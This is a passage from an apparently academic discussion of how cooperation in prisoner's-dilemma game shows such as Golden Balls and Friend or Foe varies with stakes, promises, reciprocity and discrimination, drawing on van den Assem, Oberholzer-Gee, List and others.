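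Americans and Britons contributed more than Turks and Moroccans, mostly because they expected others to contribute more. Conditional cooperation and the willingness to punish were similar in all four countries. Weber and colleagues describe a comparable result from Italy, where northerners and southerners were about equally willing to match others' contributions but northerners expected others to give more. In surveys, 5 percent of Britons and 6 percent of Americans said that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 13 percent of Turks and 20 percent of Moroccans.

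Weber and colleagues compared earlier studies that had used contribution tables. Conditional cooperators made up 59 percent of participants in the average WEIRD sample and 51 percent elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. But free riders made up 12 percent in WEIRD samples and 21 percent elsewhere, a difference that was just statistically significant. Only five samples came from non-WEIRD societies, so the comparison is weak evidence about most of the world.

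If national differences come mainly from beliefs, the objection about culture is weaker for decisions people make after learning what the other player has done. The Russian workers knew their wage before choosing their effort, so their repayment is better evidence about people in general than the amounts Bangladeshi senders were willing to risk. Rejections are an exception, since responders in Fiji and Kenya behave very differently even though they know the offer.

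Weber and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so their findings concern how much people cooperate in different countries, not how they respond to higher stakes. People who already suspect others of taking advantage might expect them to become much greedier when more money is involved. To test this, an experimenter would need to record people's expectations of others at two rates of pay in each country.

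## Game-show jackpots and the rate of cooperation

A few television game shows have had people in rich countries play a social dilemma for stakes worth months of income. Van den Assem and colleagues would have had to pay participants £2.8 million to run *Golden Balls* as an experiment. The show tests the effect of absolute stakes because a larger jackpot doesn't change the relative temptation to defect.

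### How *Golden Balls* sets the jackpot

The British channel ITV broadcast *Golden Balls* from June 2007 to December 2009. Each episode started with four strangers, usually two men and two women. A lottery machine held 100 balls, each containing a sum between £10 and £75,000. Most of the sums were near the bottom of that range, and half of the balls drawn over the show's run held £1,500 or less.

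In the first round, four contestants receive four balls each, drawn from 12 cash balls and four "killer" balls. Everyone can see the contents of two of a contestant's balls, but only she can see the other two. Each contestant tells the others what her hidden balls contain, truthfully or not, and then all four vote on who should leave. The loser's balls leave the game too, so the contestants have reason to keep people with large sums and vote out people with killer balls. The second round works the same way with three contestants, two more cash balls and one more killer ball, and leaves two finalists and ten balls.

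The producers then add another killer ball, and five of the 11 balls come out at random. A cash ball adds its sum to the jackpot, and a killer ball divides the jackpot so far by ten. The table follows an example from van den Assem and colleagues.

| Ball drawn | Jackpot afterwards |
|---|---|
| £50,000 | £50,000 |
| £1,000 | £51,000 |
| Killer | £5,100 |
| Killer | £510 |
| £25,000 | £25,510 |

If the last two balls had come out in the opposite order, the jackpot would have been only £3,010.

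Before the draw, the host tells the finalists the largest jackpot they could win, the sum of the five largest cash balls. This maximum averaged £51,493. The actual jackpot averaged £13,416, with a median of £4,300. Once they know the jackpot, the finalists talk briefly, and many promise to split. Each then secretly chooses a ball marked "split" or one marked "steal".

### Cooperation at different jackpots

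Van den Assem and colleagues analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 of the 288 broadcast episodes. The median jackpot was worth about 11 weeks of median British pay, and 21 percent of the finalists played for more than a year's pay. The largest jackpot, £100,150 (about $175,000), was worth nearly five years' pay. A trainee accountant stole all of it from a collection agent who had chosen to split.

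Overall, 52.8 percent of finalists split. Both split in 31 percent of episodes, one split and one stole in 44 percent, and both stole in 25 percent.

Finalists were much more cooperative when the jackpot was small. Of the 94 who played for £500 or less, 73.4 percent split, compared with 49 percent of the 480 who played for more. Van den Assem and colleagues put the rate at about 45 percent for medium and large jackpots and detected no further fall above £1,500.

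They also estimated the effect of the jackpot with a probit regression, a standard model for choices between two options, using the natural logarithm of the jackpot. The estimated marginal effect is −0.043 when the model also includes contestants' personal characteristics and −0.050 in a fuller version. Both estimates are highly significant. They mean that doubling the jackpot reduces the chance of splitting by about 3 percentage points, and that multiplying it by ten reduces the chance by 10 to 12 points. (Strictly, the figures apply to a reference contestant, a 20-year-old white woman without higher education who is playing for £4,300.)

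This coefficient would be a poor guide to cooperation at even larger sums. In the model, every doubling of the jackpot has a similar effect, but most of the decline on the show happened at small jackpots. The coefficient would predict a fall of 30 points or more if the jackpot rose from £4,300 to £4.3 million, although the actual rate seems to have stopped falling long before the largest jackpots.

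It is less certain that the rate is flat above £1,500. On the show, 184 finalists played for between £1,500 and £10,000, and 222 played for more than £10,000. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups' splitting rates is about 10 percentage points, so a further fall of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. Only 38 finalists played for more than £50,000, so the margin for that group's rate alone is about 16 points. The payouts give some sign that cooperation was lower when more was at stake, because both finalists stole in 25 percent of episodes, but 28 percent of the money was lost that way.

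A finalist who chose to split a £50,000 jackpot, when the opponent was 45 percent likely to do the same, gave up £11,250 on average, more than half a year's median pay. The theory that people cooperate by mistake, and do so less often when mistakes cost more, therefore doesn't fit the cooperation at large jackpots or the 73 percent rate at small ones.

A fixed amount of guilt about stealing can explain why splitting fell as jackpots rose from a few pounds to £1,500, but not why the fall stopped there, since larger prizes should have outweighed more people's scruples. The pattern fits better if around 45 percent of people split even when the jackpot is large, roughly another quarter split only when it is small, and the rest steal regardless. This assumes that the people who happened to draw small jackpots were otherwise like those who drew large ones.

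### Big peanuts

The finalists most willing to split were playing for sums that would be enormous in a laboratory. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants saw these sums as "big peanuts", because several hundred pounds seemed trivial to people who might have won tens of thousands. A contestant may accept looking bad on national television for serious money but prefer to look generous when she thinks there is little to gain.

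A simpler explanation doesn't involve context. If looking bad on television feels as unpleasant as losing £250, a contestant will split any jackpot below £500, whatever else she might have won. Comparing finalists who play for the same jackpot but could have won different amounts would help distinguish the two explanations. They should split equally often if only the actual sum matters, but those who could have won more should split more often if contestants compare the jackpot with what they might have won.

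To test this, van den Assem and colleagues added the largest possible jackpot to their model. This maximum was only weakly correlated with the actual jackpot (0.30) because the draw depended so much on luck. Across all episodes, a higher maximum was associated with more splitting, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.139). They then considered whether the maximum had mattered more in the early episodes, when contestants had seen little or nothing of the show and had no other way to judge what a good jackpot was.

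The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. The first two rows come from one model, and the last two come from another that divides the episodes into two groups.

| Change | Effect on the chance of splitting |
|---|---|
| Actual jackpot doubles | −3 |
| Largest possible jackpot doubles, before any episode had aired | +12 |
| Largest possible jackpot doubles, first 149 episodes | +10 |
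| Largest possible jackpot doubles, last 138 episodes | −2 (not significant) |

Suppose two pairs of early finalists both play for £4,300, but one pair could have won £40,000 and the other £80,000. By these estimates, members of the second pair are about 12 percentage points more likely to split. Because the maximum varied much less from episode to episode than the actual jackpot did, a typical difference in either (one standard deviation of its logarithm) changed the chance of splitting by a similar amount, about 10 percentage points.

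Van den Assem and colleagues think the effect disappeared because later contestants had learned from television what people usually won. Those contestants could compare their jackpot with many others instead of relying on the maximum the host had just announced. This is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. The decline in the effect as more episodes aired is only moderately significant (p = 0.037), and the number of episodes aired is a rough measure of how many a contestant had watched. The paper also presents the comparison of early and late episodes as a response to the weak result for the show as a whole. Looking at subgroups after an inconclusive overall result makes it more likely that any pattern found is due to chance.

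Evidence about risk makes the explanation more convincing. In *Deal or No Deal*, contestants repeatedly choose between a sum of money and a gamble. Van den Assem and colleagues describe a 2008 study of the show by Thierry Post and others. In that study, contestants who had been unlucky and had only thousands of euros left to play for showed little or no aversion to risk. Post's team also ran classroom versions with two sets of prizes.

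| Version | Average prize | Largest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom, smaller prizes | €40 | €500 |
| Classroom, larger prizes | €400 | €5,000 |
| Television | €400,000 | €5,000,000 |

Within each classroom version, students became more cautious as the sum at stake grew. But students playing for the larger prizes were no more cautious than those playing for the smaller ones, and both groups' choices were much like those of the television contestants. People evidently judged a sum by the range of prizes in their own game.

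The experiments near Tokyo described earlier had a similar result for cooperation. Both there and on *Golden Balls*, seeing that a sum was comparatively small seems to have encouraged people to cooperate. If so, the show's fall in cooperation from 73 to about 45 percent reflects generosity with small sums more than greed for large ones.

### *Friend or Foe* and its Dutch counterpart

The American show *Friend or Foe*, first broadcast in 2002, offered smaller prizes. Six strangers formed three teams of two, partly by choosing one another, and answered trivia questions worth $500 or $1,000 each. After each of three rounds, the team with the lowest score left the show and played for the money it had earned. A team with no correct answers still had $200 to play for. A perfect team could have played for about $22,000, but the largest actual prize was $16,400.

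Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues studied 315 games and found no clear relationship between the size of the prize and the share of players who chose "friend". The introduction to their 2004 draft gives that share as 55 percent for prizes under $3,000, 54 percent for those above $3,000 and 55 percent for those above $5,000, but its results section gives 45 percent. An earlier version, *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003), contains the same contradiction.

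The figure of 45 percent is almost certainly right. The results table in the 2004 draft shows that 55 percent of players chose foe. *Coöperatie in spelshows*, a Dutch-language survey of game-show research by van den Assem and van Dolder, also gives a cooperation rate of 45 percent for the version that appeared in 2010. The winnings also fit this figure. Each player took home 34 percent of the prize money on average, so a team took home 68 percent, and the other 32 percent was lost because both players chose foe. If teams form at random, both players will choose foe in about 30 percent of games when 45 percent of players choose friend, but in only about 20 percent when 55 percent do.

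The introduction therefore seems to have reported the share who chose foe as the share who chose friend. The corrected rates of cooperation are about 45 percent for prizes under $3,000, 46 percent above $3,000 and 45 percent above $5,000. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding, that the rate barely changes with the size of the prize. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues conclude in the published paper's abstract that contestants give up large sums to cooperate.

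They also estimated the effect of the prize separately for each of the show's two seasons. Players were slightly more likely to choose friend for larger prizes in the first season and slightly less likely in the second, but neither effect was significant. Pooling the two estimates, and assuming the model used natural logarithms, gives a fall in cooperation of about 2 percentage points when the prize is multiplied by ten, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 7. The average fall on *Golden Balls*, 10 to 12 points, is at or just beyond the edge of this range. The two shows may therefore differ less than the contrast between "highly significant" and "no effect" suggests.

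At small prizes, though, the shows differ. On *Golden Balls*, nearly three-quarters of finalists split jackpots of up to £500, or about $875. On *Friend or Foe*, the only hint of extra cooperation was at exactly $200, the sum for teams with no correct answers, and even this could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). If people cooperated more whenever the sum was below a fixed dollar amount, players on *Friend or Foe* should have cooperated more at $700 too. The big-peanuts explanation can account for the difference, because the average prize on *Friend or Foe* was only about $3,300, so $700 would not have looked so small. Differences in country, format and preparation for the final choice could also have contributed.

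In *A Natural Experiment of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, List (2006) analysed 117 games from the first season of *Friend or Foe*, with an average prize of $3,705. Half of the players cooperated. In nearly a quarter of the games neither player did, and those teams lost almost $100,000 in total. The effect of the prize was marginally significant in one model, but so small that List called it negligible. List worked independently of Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues but studied games from the same season, so this confirms their analysis without adding new players.

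On the Dutch show *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* ("Will he share or not?"), five contestants competed in a quiz, and the best player chose an opponent for the final, where the two played for their combined winnings. This show had the most surprising result: van den Assem and van Dolder report that Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2010) found that cooperation increased with the prize. But the sample was only 69 games. If the 138 finalists had been split evenly between low and high prizes, a difference in cooperation of 15 percentage points between the two groups could have been due to chance.

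The table compares the shows.

| Study | Games | Average prize | Smallest and largest prize | Players who cooperated | Cooperation as the prize grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Assem and colleagues, *Golden Balls* | 287 | £13,416 | £3 and £100,150 | 53% | Falls, then roughly flat above £1,500 |
| Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues, *Friend or Foe* | 315 | $3,300 | $200 and $16,400 | 45% | No clear change |
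| List, first season of *Friend or Foe* | 117 | $3,705 | $200 and $16,400 | 50% | Negligible change |
| Belot and colleagues, Dutch show | 69 | €2,977 | €380 and €26,600 | 43% | Rises |

The average jackpot on *Golden Balls* was about seven times as large as on *Friend or Foe*, yet *Golden Balls* finalists cooperated slightly more often. Other differences between the shows could easily outweigh an effect of stakes, but the comparison does not support the idea that cooperation collapses once the prize reaches tens of thousands of dollars.

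Whether these rates are high by laboratory standards depends on the comparison. Van den Assem and colleagues consider 53 percent similar to the usual result in experiments, while List cites a rate of about a third for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. List identifies several features of the show that could have made players more cooperative, including the audience, the chance to choose a partner and the fact that partners had earned the money together.

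### Prizes earned by skill or set by chance

On *Friend or Foe* and the Dutch show, players who did well in the quiz played for more money. They may also have been richer or better educated, and such people may be more willing to share. If so, their generosity could have hidden a tendency for larger prizes to reduce cooperation. It could even explain why cooperation rose with the prize on the Dutch show.

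Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues checked this by recording how many questions each player had answered correctly and incorrectly. When they included these contributions in their model, measured in answers or in dollars, the prize still had no effect. This makes quiz skill a less likely explanation, but the check can't correct for differences in wealth or generosity between players with the same score.

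Teams that played for larger prizes had also stayed on the show longer and could watch other teams make their choices. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues therefore also compared teams that had left in the same round, and again found no relationship between the prize and cooperation.

*Golden Balls* provides better evidence because luck matters much more. Contestants had some influence through their votes. By the third round, the average cash ball held £6,775, compared with £5,654 for all the cash balls drawn, and 3.14 killer balls were in play, compared with the 3.67 that random voting would have left. But the jackpot then depended on which five balls came out. The fuller model controls for the largest possible jackpot, so its estimate for the actual jackpot compares finalists who had similar possibilities but different luck. That estimate is still highly significant, so skill is unlikely to explain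 why people split small jackpots more often.

### Selection by the producers

People apply to appear on game shows, and producers choose those they think will make good television. Applicants for *Golden Balls* filled in a detailed form and went to an audition, and the producers aimed for "a good mix of characters". The contestants then decided who would reach the final, and they may have voted out people they did not want to face there. The overall cooperation rate might therefore be quite different among people who would never apply.

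Van den Assem and colleagues reply that laboratory participants select themselves too. Their finalists were 18 to 73 years old, and only 9 percent were students. They describe the finalists as largely middle-class and closer to a cross-section of the population than the participants in most experiments. Their intuition is that selection had little effect, but they admit that they can't prove it.

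Selection is less of a problem for estimating the effect of the jackpot than for estimating the overall rate of cooperation, because the producers had chosen the contestants, and the contestants had chosen the finalists, before anyone knew what the jackpot would be. Selection could still matter if people who like game shows respond to money differently from other people. Someone who applies for the excitement, for example, may treat a large sum more lightly than someone who needs it to pay off a debt. Few of the finalists were very poor, so the show provides little evidence about what people do when a prize could rescue them from hardship.

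A related worry is that producers might script the results. Van den Assem and van Dolder know of no proven case of this in a show used in research. They mention one accusation, in which a rival programme claimed that the Italian version of *Deal or No Deal* used actors as contestants, but the show's makers denied it. Scripting every episode would also risk alienating viewers and sponsors for little gain.

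### The television audience

A contestant who steals is seen by a studio audience and perhaps millions of viewers, and she may worry about what her employer or neighbours will think. List suggests that contestants are in effect playing a repeated game with the audience, so even a selfish person might cooperate to protect her reputation. Most experiments find that people act less selfishly when others can observe them. In other work that List describes, traders behaved generously in a controlled experiment but much more selfishly in their normal market when they didn't know they were being watched.

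The audience could also have the opposite effect. Van den Assem and colleagues point out that a contestant might not want to look like a fool who let someone take her money. They can't measure either effect from the show, because every finalist played in front of an audience. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues cite a figure showing that only 0.6 percent of American cable households watched *Friend or Foe*, although players may have told friends and family to watch.

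If contestants feared looking bad equally at every jackpot, that fear would raise cooperation most when the jackpot was small. It could help explain the high rate below £500, but not why 45 percent of finalists split at much higher sums. But the fear may grow with the jackpot. Stealing £100,000 from someone is more memorable than stealing £100, and a clip of the largest theft on *Golden Balls* spread widely online. If stealing a larger prize does more damage to a contestant's reputation, cooperation may look less sensitive to stakes on the shows than it would be in private.

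Van den Assem and colleagues argue that every setting is special in some way, and that people at work also make many decisions in front of others. Van den Assem and van Dolder add that people in anonymous experiments made the same kinds of choices as contestants on *Deal or No Deal*. This is reassuring about decisions under risk, which affect only the person who makes them, but it may not apply to cooperation, because a contestant who cheats someone on television has more to be ashamed of.

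### Money the contestants had only just won

The finalists owned none of the jackpot before the show, and people may find it easier to risk money they won a few minutes ago than money they have saved over years. A finalist who chooses to split £20,000 and gets nothing is no poorer than before, whereas a business that loses £20,000 by trusting a partner may have to lay someone off.

This objection applies to most of the experiments too, since their participants play with money the experimenter has just given them, so it is no reason to trust laboratory results over game shows. It also can't explain the pattern within *Golden Balls*, where every jackpot was equally new to its players. But it is a good reason not to assume that 45 percent of people would cooperate if their own savings were at stake.

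How people got the money may also affect whether they cooperate. On *Friend or Foe*, partners had earned it together, which might make an equal split seem fair or the stronger player feel entitled to more. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues found some evidence of gratitude in the first season, when players who had contributed fewer correct answers than their partner were more likely to choose friend. This pattern disappeared in the second season.

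### The weak form of the dilemma

On the game shows, cooperating with a defector costs a player nothing, unlike in a standard prisoner's dilemma. Van den Assem and van Dolder describe the game as exactly between a prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, in which a player facing a defector does better to cooperate.

In the weak form, the cooperation rate could in principle stay the same whatever the prize. A finalist who is certain that her opponent will steal gets nothing whichever she chooses, so splitting costs her nothing whether the prize is £100 or £100,000. If many of the splitters thought this way, the shows would be poor evidence of people's willingness to give up money.

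Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only for someone who is certain of being cheated. Such certainty would be strange when 45 percent of players choose friend. If a finalist thinks there is even a 10 percent chance that her opponent will split, choosing to split a £50,000 jackpot rather than steal it costs her £2,500 on average. The players' reactions also suggest that many had not expected to be cheated. Those who chose friend and lost everything often looked sad or angry, and the broadcaster sometimes had to bleep out what they said to their partners.

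Still, the weak form probably makes cooperation easier. A pessimistic player expects to give up much less by cooperating than a trusting one does, and neither loses anything more by cooperating if the other player steals. In a standard dilemma with the same prizes, players who expected to be cheated would have an additional reason to steal. How many players this would affect depends on how pessimistic they were, and the researchers had no record of what each player expected.

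## Conditional cooperation when the other player's choice must be guessed

As many people could cooperate for $10,000 as for $500 even if they no longer matched one another, cooperating with cooperators and defecting on defectors. The table shows two imaginary populations in which half of all players cooperate.

| | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices unrelated to the partner's | 25% | 50% | 25% |
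| Choices that always match the partner's | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If higher stakes stopped people from matching each other's choices, the outcomes could move from the bottom row to the top row while the cooperation rate stayed at 50 percent.

Results on *Golden Balls* look similar to the top row. Both finalists split in 31 percent of episodes and both stole in 25 percent. Van den Assem and colleagues calculate that these figures would have been 28 and 22 percent if the finalists' choices were unrelated. They consider the difference small, since both finalists play for the same jackpot, which should make their choices somewhat alike anyway.

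Contestants may want to match each other even when their choices turn out to be unrelated. They choose at the same moment, so anyone who wants to match has to guess, and if the guesses are poor, the pairs will look random. A person who cooperates may be responding to an act she has seen, to one specified for her, as the Zurich students did when they filled in their contribution tables, or to one she only expects. She may also be repaying something the other person did earlier, whatever she expects now. Most laboratory evidence of conditional cooperation concerns acts that people can see or that the experimenter specifies, whereas game show contestants mostly have to rely on expectations.

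### What contestants could learn from watching

The producers of *Friend or Foe* taped the 40 episodes of the first season before any of them aired, so those contestants could not learn from watching the show how strangers play. They taped another 65 episodes in late summer 2002, after the first season had started airing twice every weekday, so contestants in the second season could have watched up to 120 games. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues used this difference to test whether people cooperate when they expect cooperation.

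They illustrate the effect of better information with a simple example. Half of the players always choose foe. The other half are conditional cooperators, who choose friend if they think the other player is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If nobody can tell the two types apart, every conditional cooperator sees a 50 percent chance that the other player will choose friend, and so chooses friend too. Both players choose foe only when two always-foe players meet, which happens in a quarter of games.

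Now suppose everyone can recognize the other player's type. Two conditional cooperators still choose friend. But in the half of all games where a conditional cooperator meets someone who always chooses foe, she now chooses foe too, so the share of games in which both choose foe rises from a quarter to three-quarters.

| | Types hidden | Types known |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose friend | 25% | 25% |
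| One chooses friend | 50% | 0% |
| Both choose foe | 25% | 75% |
| Average winnings of a conditional cooperator | 25% of the prize | 25% of the prize |
| Average winnings of an always-foe player | 50% of the prize | 0% |

Conditional cooperators win no more money than before, because players win nothing whether they are cheated or choose foe against another foe. They do avoid the dismay of being cheated. Players who always choose foe now win nothing, because they have no one left to exploit.

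Real contestants couldn't see each other's types, but they could see sex, race and approximate age. In the first season, 53 percent of men and 46 percent of women chose foe. The rates were 65 percent for players aged 27 or under and 39 percent for older players, and 58 percent for black players and 48 percent for white players. First-season players did not respond to their partners' sex, race or age (p = 0.96 in a joint test). The table shows how often players chose foe in each season.

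| Player and partner | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Women with women | 44% | 45% |
| Women with men | 48% | 66% |
| Players over 27 with others over 27 | 40% | 55% |
| Players over 27 with younger players | 38% | 62% |
| White players with white players | 51% | 53% |
| White players with black players | 46% | 75% |

In each pair of rows, defection rose more against the group that had defected more in the first season. Men and younger players did not begin to distinguish between these groups, which is what Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues expected of people who would choose foe whatever their partner was like.

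The large increases are individually significant, but the theory depends on the difference between increases. For women, that means comparing the 18-point rise against male opponents with the 1-point rise against female opponents. The one-sided p-values for these differences are 0.07 for sex, 0.21 for age and 0.08 for race, and two-sided tests would double them. The figure for race looks like a mistake in the draft, because the rates and group sizes in its table imply a p-value of about 0.01. A joint test also favours the theory. In the second season, pairs of women, pairs of older players and pairs of white players behaved differently from what each player's own traits would predict (p = 0.01), but in the first season they did not (p = 0.71).

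The result for age fits poorly with the idea that contestants learned from watching the show. Age was by far the best guide to behaviour in the first season, with a gap of 26 percentage points between younger and older players. The gaps of 7 points for sex and 10 for race were small enough to be due to chance. A careful viewer should therefore have paid most attention to age, but the evidence that players began to discriminate is weakest for age. Some contestants may have relied on stereotypes they already held, which the show seemed to confirm.

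Overall, 58 percent of players chose foe in the second season, up from 49 percent in the first. The share of prize money lost because both players chose foe rose from about a fifth to about two-fifths, so average winnings per player fell from 39 to 30 percent of the prize. As in the example, the losses fell mostly on players whom others had come to distrust.

| | Share of the prize won, first season | Second season |
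|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 36% |
| Men | 43% | 26% |
| Players over 27 | 36% | 31% |
| Players aged 27 or under | 45% | 30% |
| White players | 35% | 33% |
| Black players | 52% | 13% |

### Learning or discrimination

If white players defect more often against black partners, they may expect black partners to defect, or they may dislike them. Economists call the first explanation statistical discrimination, meaning that people judge an individual by what they believe about the group. The second is a taste for discrimination, which people will indulge even when it costs them money.

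List found signs of a taste for discrimination in the first season, though not in the final choice between friend and foe, where a partner's characteristics had no significant effect. They appeared earlier, when contestants chose their partners. In general people chose sensibly, but they tended to avoid older contestants. This was a poor way to make money, because older players cooperated more, and they earned about as much as younger ones in the quiz ($3,839 and $3,603 per team). List interprets the pattern as a general distaste for older participants. (One sentence of the paper says that older participants cooperated less, but its tables and its stated results say the opposite.)

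A fixed dislike of black partners can't explain the change between seasons. In the first season, white players chose foe slightly less often with black partners than with white ones, so they showed no sign of a taste for discrimination. Either the second-season contestants were more prejudiced, or something they had seen or heard changed how they expected black partners to behave. A change in expectations seems more likely, since the producers had no obvious reason to recruit more prejudiced people.

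But the contestants may have been wrong to conclude that black players generally tend to defect. Black players almost never had a black partner, and Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues point out that their high rate of defection could reflect what they expected from white players. A viewer who took it for a general tendency would defect when paired with a black player, which would give black players more reason to defect. Black players' rate of choosing foe with white partners rose from 57 to 70 percent between the seasons. Players who try to match the choice they expect can thus bring about the defection they fear.

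### Promises that predict cooperation

Finalists on *Golden Balls* talked just before choosing, which gave them a better clue to each other's choice than age or sex. Van den Assem and colleagues counted a promise only if a finalist said unambiguously that she would split or would not steal. About half of the finalists made such a promise, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. Nothing else in the data predicted cooperation as well. Since 53 percent of all finalists split, this difference implies that about two-thirds of those who promised did so, compared with little more than a third of the others.

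Finalists who had received a promise from their opponent were 8 points less likely to split (p = 0.053). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 16-point fall to roughly no change, so a substantial positive response on average is very unlikely. According to van den Assem and colleagues, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven obtained a similar result on the Dutch show. There, promises also predicted cooperation only when players volunteered them, not when the host had asked for them.

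Players who plan to steal have good reason to press the other finalist for a promise, which would produce the negative effect even if promises don't make people less likely to cooperate. But this could hide a strong tendency to reward promises only if players who planned to steal were much better at getting promises than those who talked honestly.

The wording of a statement matters too. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) starts from the idea that people who plan to defect still dislike lying, so they prefer statements they can later interpret as true. The paper classifies game-show contestants' statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. A contestant who says she will split and then steals has lied. If she says only that she hopes they will both go home with something, she has not quite lied. If she says she will split as long as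 the other player does, she can claim afterwards that she expected the other player to steal.

Conditional and implicit statements were both associated with less cooperation. This makes it hard to identify conditional cooperators by what they say, because a promise to cooperate if the other player does describes their attitude exactly. The condition also gives players an excuse for defecting. On *Friend or Foe*, some players who had taken everything explained that they had wrongly expected the other player to choose foe. An honest conditional cooperator might say the same, and viewers can't tell her from someone who wanted the money.

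### Opponents' characteristics on *Golden Balls*

Age also predicted men's choices on *Golden Balls*. Van den Assem and colleagues estimate that men's likelihood of splitting rose by more than a percentage point with each year of age, while women's did not change significantly. At 20, men were an estimated 22 percentage points less likely than women to split, but from the age of 46 they were significantly more likely to do so.

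Finalists made little use of this information. Their opponents' characteristics, taken together, had no significant effect on their choices. Education was the one clear exception. Finalists split about 12 percentage points more often with better-educated opponents, although education only modestly predicted behaviour. Van den Assem and colleagues also combined each opponent's characteristics and promises into a single forecast of whether that opponent would split, but the forecast had no effect on finalists' choices. Finalists did not begin to use this information as more episodes aired, although players on *Friend or Foe* apparently had.

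The two shows may not conflict as much as this suggests. On *Golden Balls*, players were an estimated 12 percentage points less likely to split when facing a man rather than a woman, which is the same direction as on *Friend or Foe*. The effect isn't significant (p = 0.14), but its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 4, which includes the 17-point difference that emerged among women on *Friend or Foe*. Neither show provides enough data to measure such responses precisely. The lack of response to promises is better established, and harder to explain because promises were so informative.

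### Repaying a vote

A *Golden Balls* finalist also sometimes had reason to resent her opponent, because that person had voted to remove her in an earlier round. The votes were secret, but van den Assem and colleagues could work out 95 percent of them from the tally and the discussion, and presumably the contestants often could too.

Only 28 of the 574 finalists had received a vote from their opponent. These 28 were about 21 percentage points less likely to split (p = 0.019), though with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from 4 to 39 points. Van den Assem and colleagues see this as evidence of reciprocal preferences, a desire to repay unkindness with unkindness, but they also consider three other explanations.

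Contestants might have voted against people who already seemed uncooperative. In that case, votes from other contestants should also predict stealing, and they don't. A finalist might want a reputation for not letting anyone mistreat her. But when the host asked finalists to explain their choices afterwards, nobody used the chance to advertise such a reputation. (Nobody seems to have mentioned revenge either, so this silence doesn't favour the authors' explanation.)

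The remaining possibility is that a finalist takes her opponent's earlier vote against her as a warning that the opponent will steal. Van den Assem and colleagues reply that this inference would be wrong, because people who had voted against their opponent were about as likely to split as anyone else. But finalists could still have held this mistaken belief, and a finalist who did might steal because she expected a theft rather than to retaliate for the vote.

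Revenge was also cheap on *Golden Balls*. A player who punishes someone in a public goods game loses money, while a finalist who steals from someone who voted against her may win the whole jackpot. The vote may have given her a reason not to feel guilty about a choice that was already tempting, so the result doesn't show that people will give up money to retaliate when the stakes are high.

Lying, however, did not make a finalist's opponent less likely to split, though it was common. Of the finalists, 41 percent had lied about their hidden balls in the first round and 36 percent in the second, and everyone had seen the lies exposed. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants regarded lying as part of the game, like bluffing in poker, and that a lie told to everyone is less offensive than a vote against one person. *Deception and reciprocity* reports an experiment that supports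 the idea that people care about how someone has treated them in particular. After a dictator game, recipients could lie to the giver at the giver's expense. The less they had received, the more often they lied, largely in response to the giver's intentions.

Kindness may have the same effect. On *Friend or Foe*, two or three contestants sometimes wanted the same partner, who then picked one of them. List found that both players in these teams were 23 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players in teams whose members had not chosen each other at the first attempt. Either the players were repaying the kindness of being chosen, or they were good at picking trustworthy partners.

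### Unable to predict or unwilling to match

Van den Assem and colleagues offer two explanations for why finalists ignored such good evidence of what their opponents would do. Finalists may have been unable to predict each other's choices or failed to try, or they may not have wanted to match them. The researchers prefer the first explanation because the votes suggest that contestants do have reciprocal preferences. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the vote result might itself come from mistaken predictions.

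There is better evidence that people are poor at predicting who will cooperate. In a study by Belot and others, described by Van den Assem and colleagues, people watched clips from the Dutch show and rated how likely each contestant was to cooperate. On average, they rated contestants who went on to cooperate only seven points higher than those who went on to defect. Finalists had met their opponents in person, but they also had to decide under pressure, with a lot of money to lose.

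Still, anyone can notice that another player has promised to split. If finalists wanted to match the other player's choice and failed to, they must have thought promises were worth very little. That would be an understandable mistake after two rounds of routine lying. But those lies did not predict what the players who told them would do in the final, so they were not a good reason to dismiss promises.

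Alternatively, finalists may have believed the promises but not wanted to match their opponents' choices. This is more plausible in the weak form of the dilemma, because a finalist loses no money by splitting when she expects her opponent to steal, and she can still steal when she expects a split. A finalist who chose this way would respond to a promise in the opposite way from a conditional cooperator. If a promise led 20 percent of finalists to switch from stealing to splitting and 28 percent to switch from splitting to stealing, the net effect would be the 8-point fall in splitting that van den Assem and colleagues found, even though nearly half of the finalists had responded.

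The averages can't distinguish this mixture from a population that ignored promises altogether. To tell them apart, a producer would have to ask finalists privately, before they chose, what they expected the other player to do. If those who expected a split were more likely to split, the problem would be predicting the other player's choice. If they were no more likely to, the problem would be unwillingness to match that choice, or a mixture of matchers and opportunists. Without such a record, difficulty with prediction seems the better explanation for most finalists, because many people, including some who play for large sums, return cooperation when they know about it.

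### When the first move is visible

Neither research team reports whether finalists responded differently to votes, promises or traits when the jackpot was larger. A sequential prisoner's dilemma can provide more direct evidence of willingness to match cooperation, because the second mover sees the first mover's choice. If she stops returning cooperation as the stakes rise, pessimism about the other player can't be the reason.

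The linear theory of inequality aversion gives a simple rule for a second mover who has seen the other cooperate. If she cooperates too, both receive R. If she defects, she receives T but is ahead by T − S, which she dislikes. She therefore returns cooperation if

b ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

where b is the strength of her dislike of being ahead. In the running example, b must be at least 2/5, or 0.4. The other parameter of the theory, her dislike of being behind, no longer matters, because she can't be cheated. Raising T to 10 while leaving the other payoffs alone raises the threshold to 0.7, so fewer people should return cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves it at 0.4.

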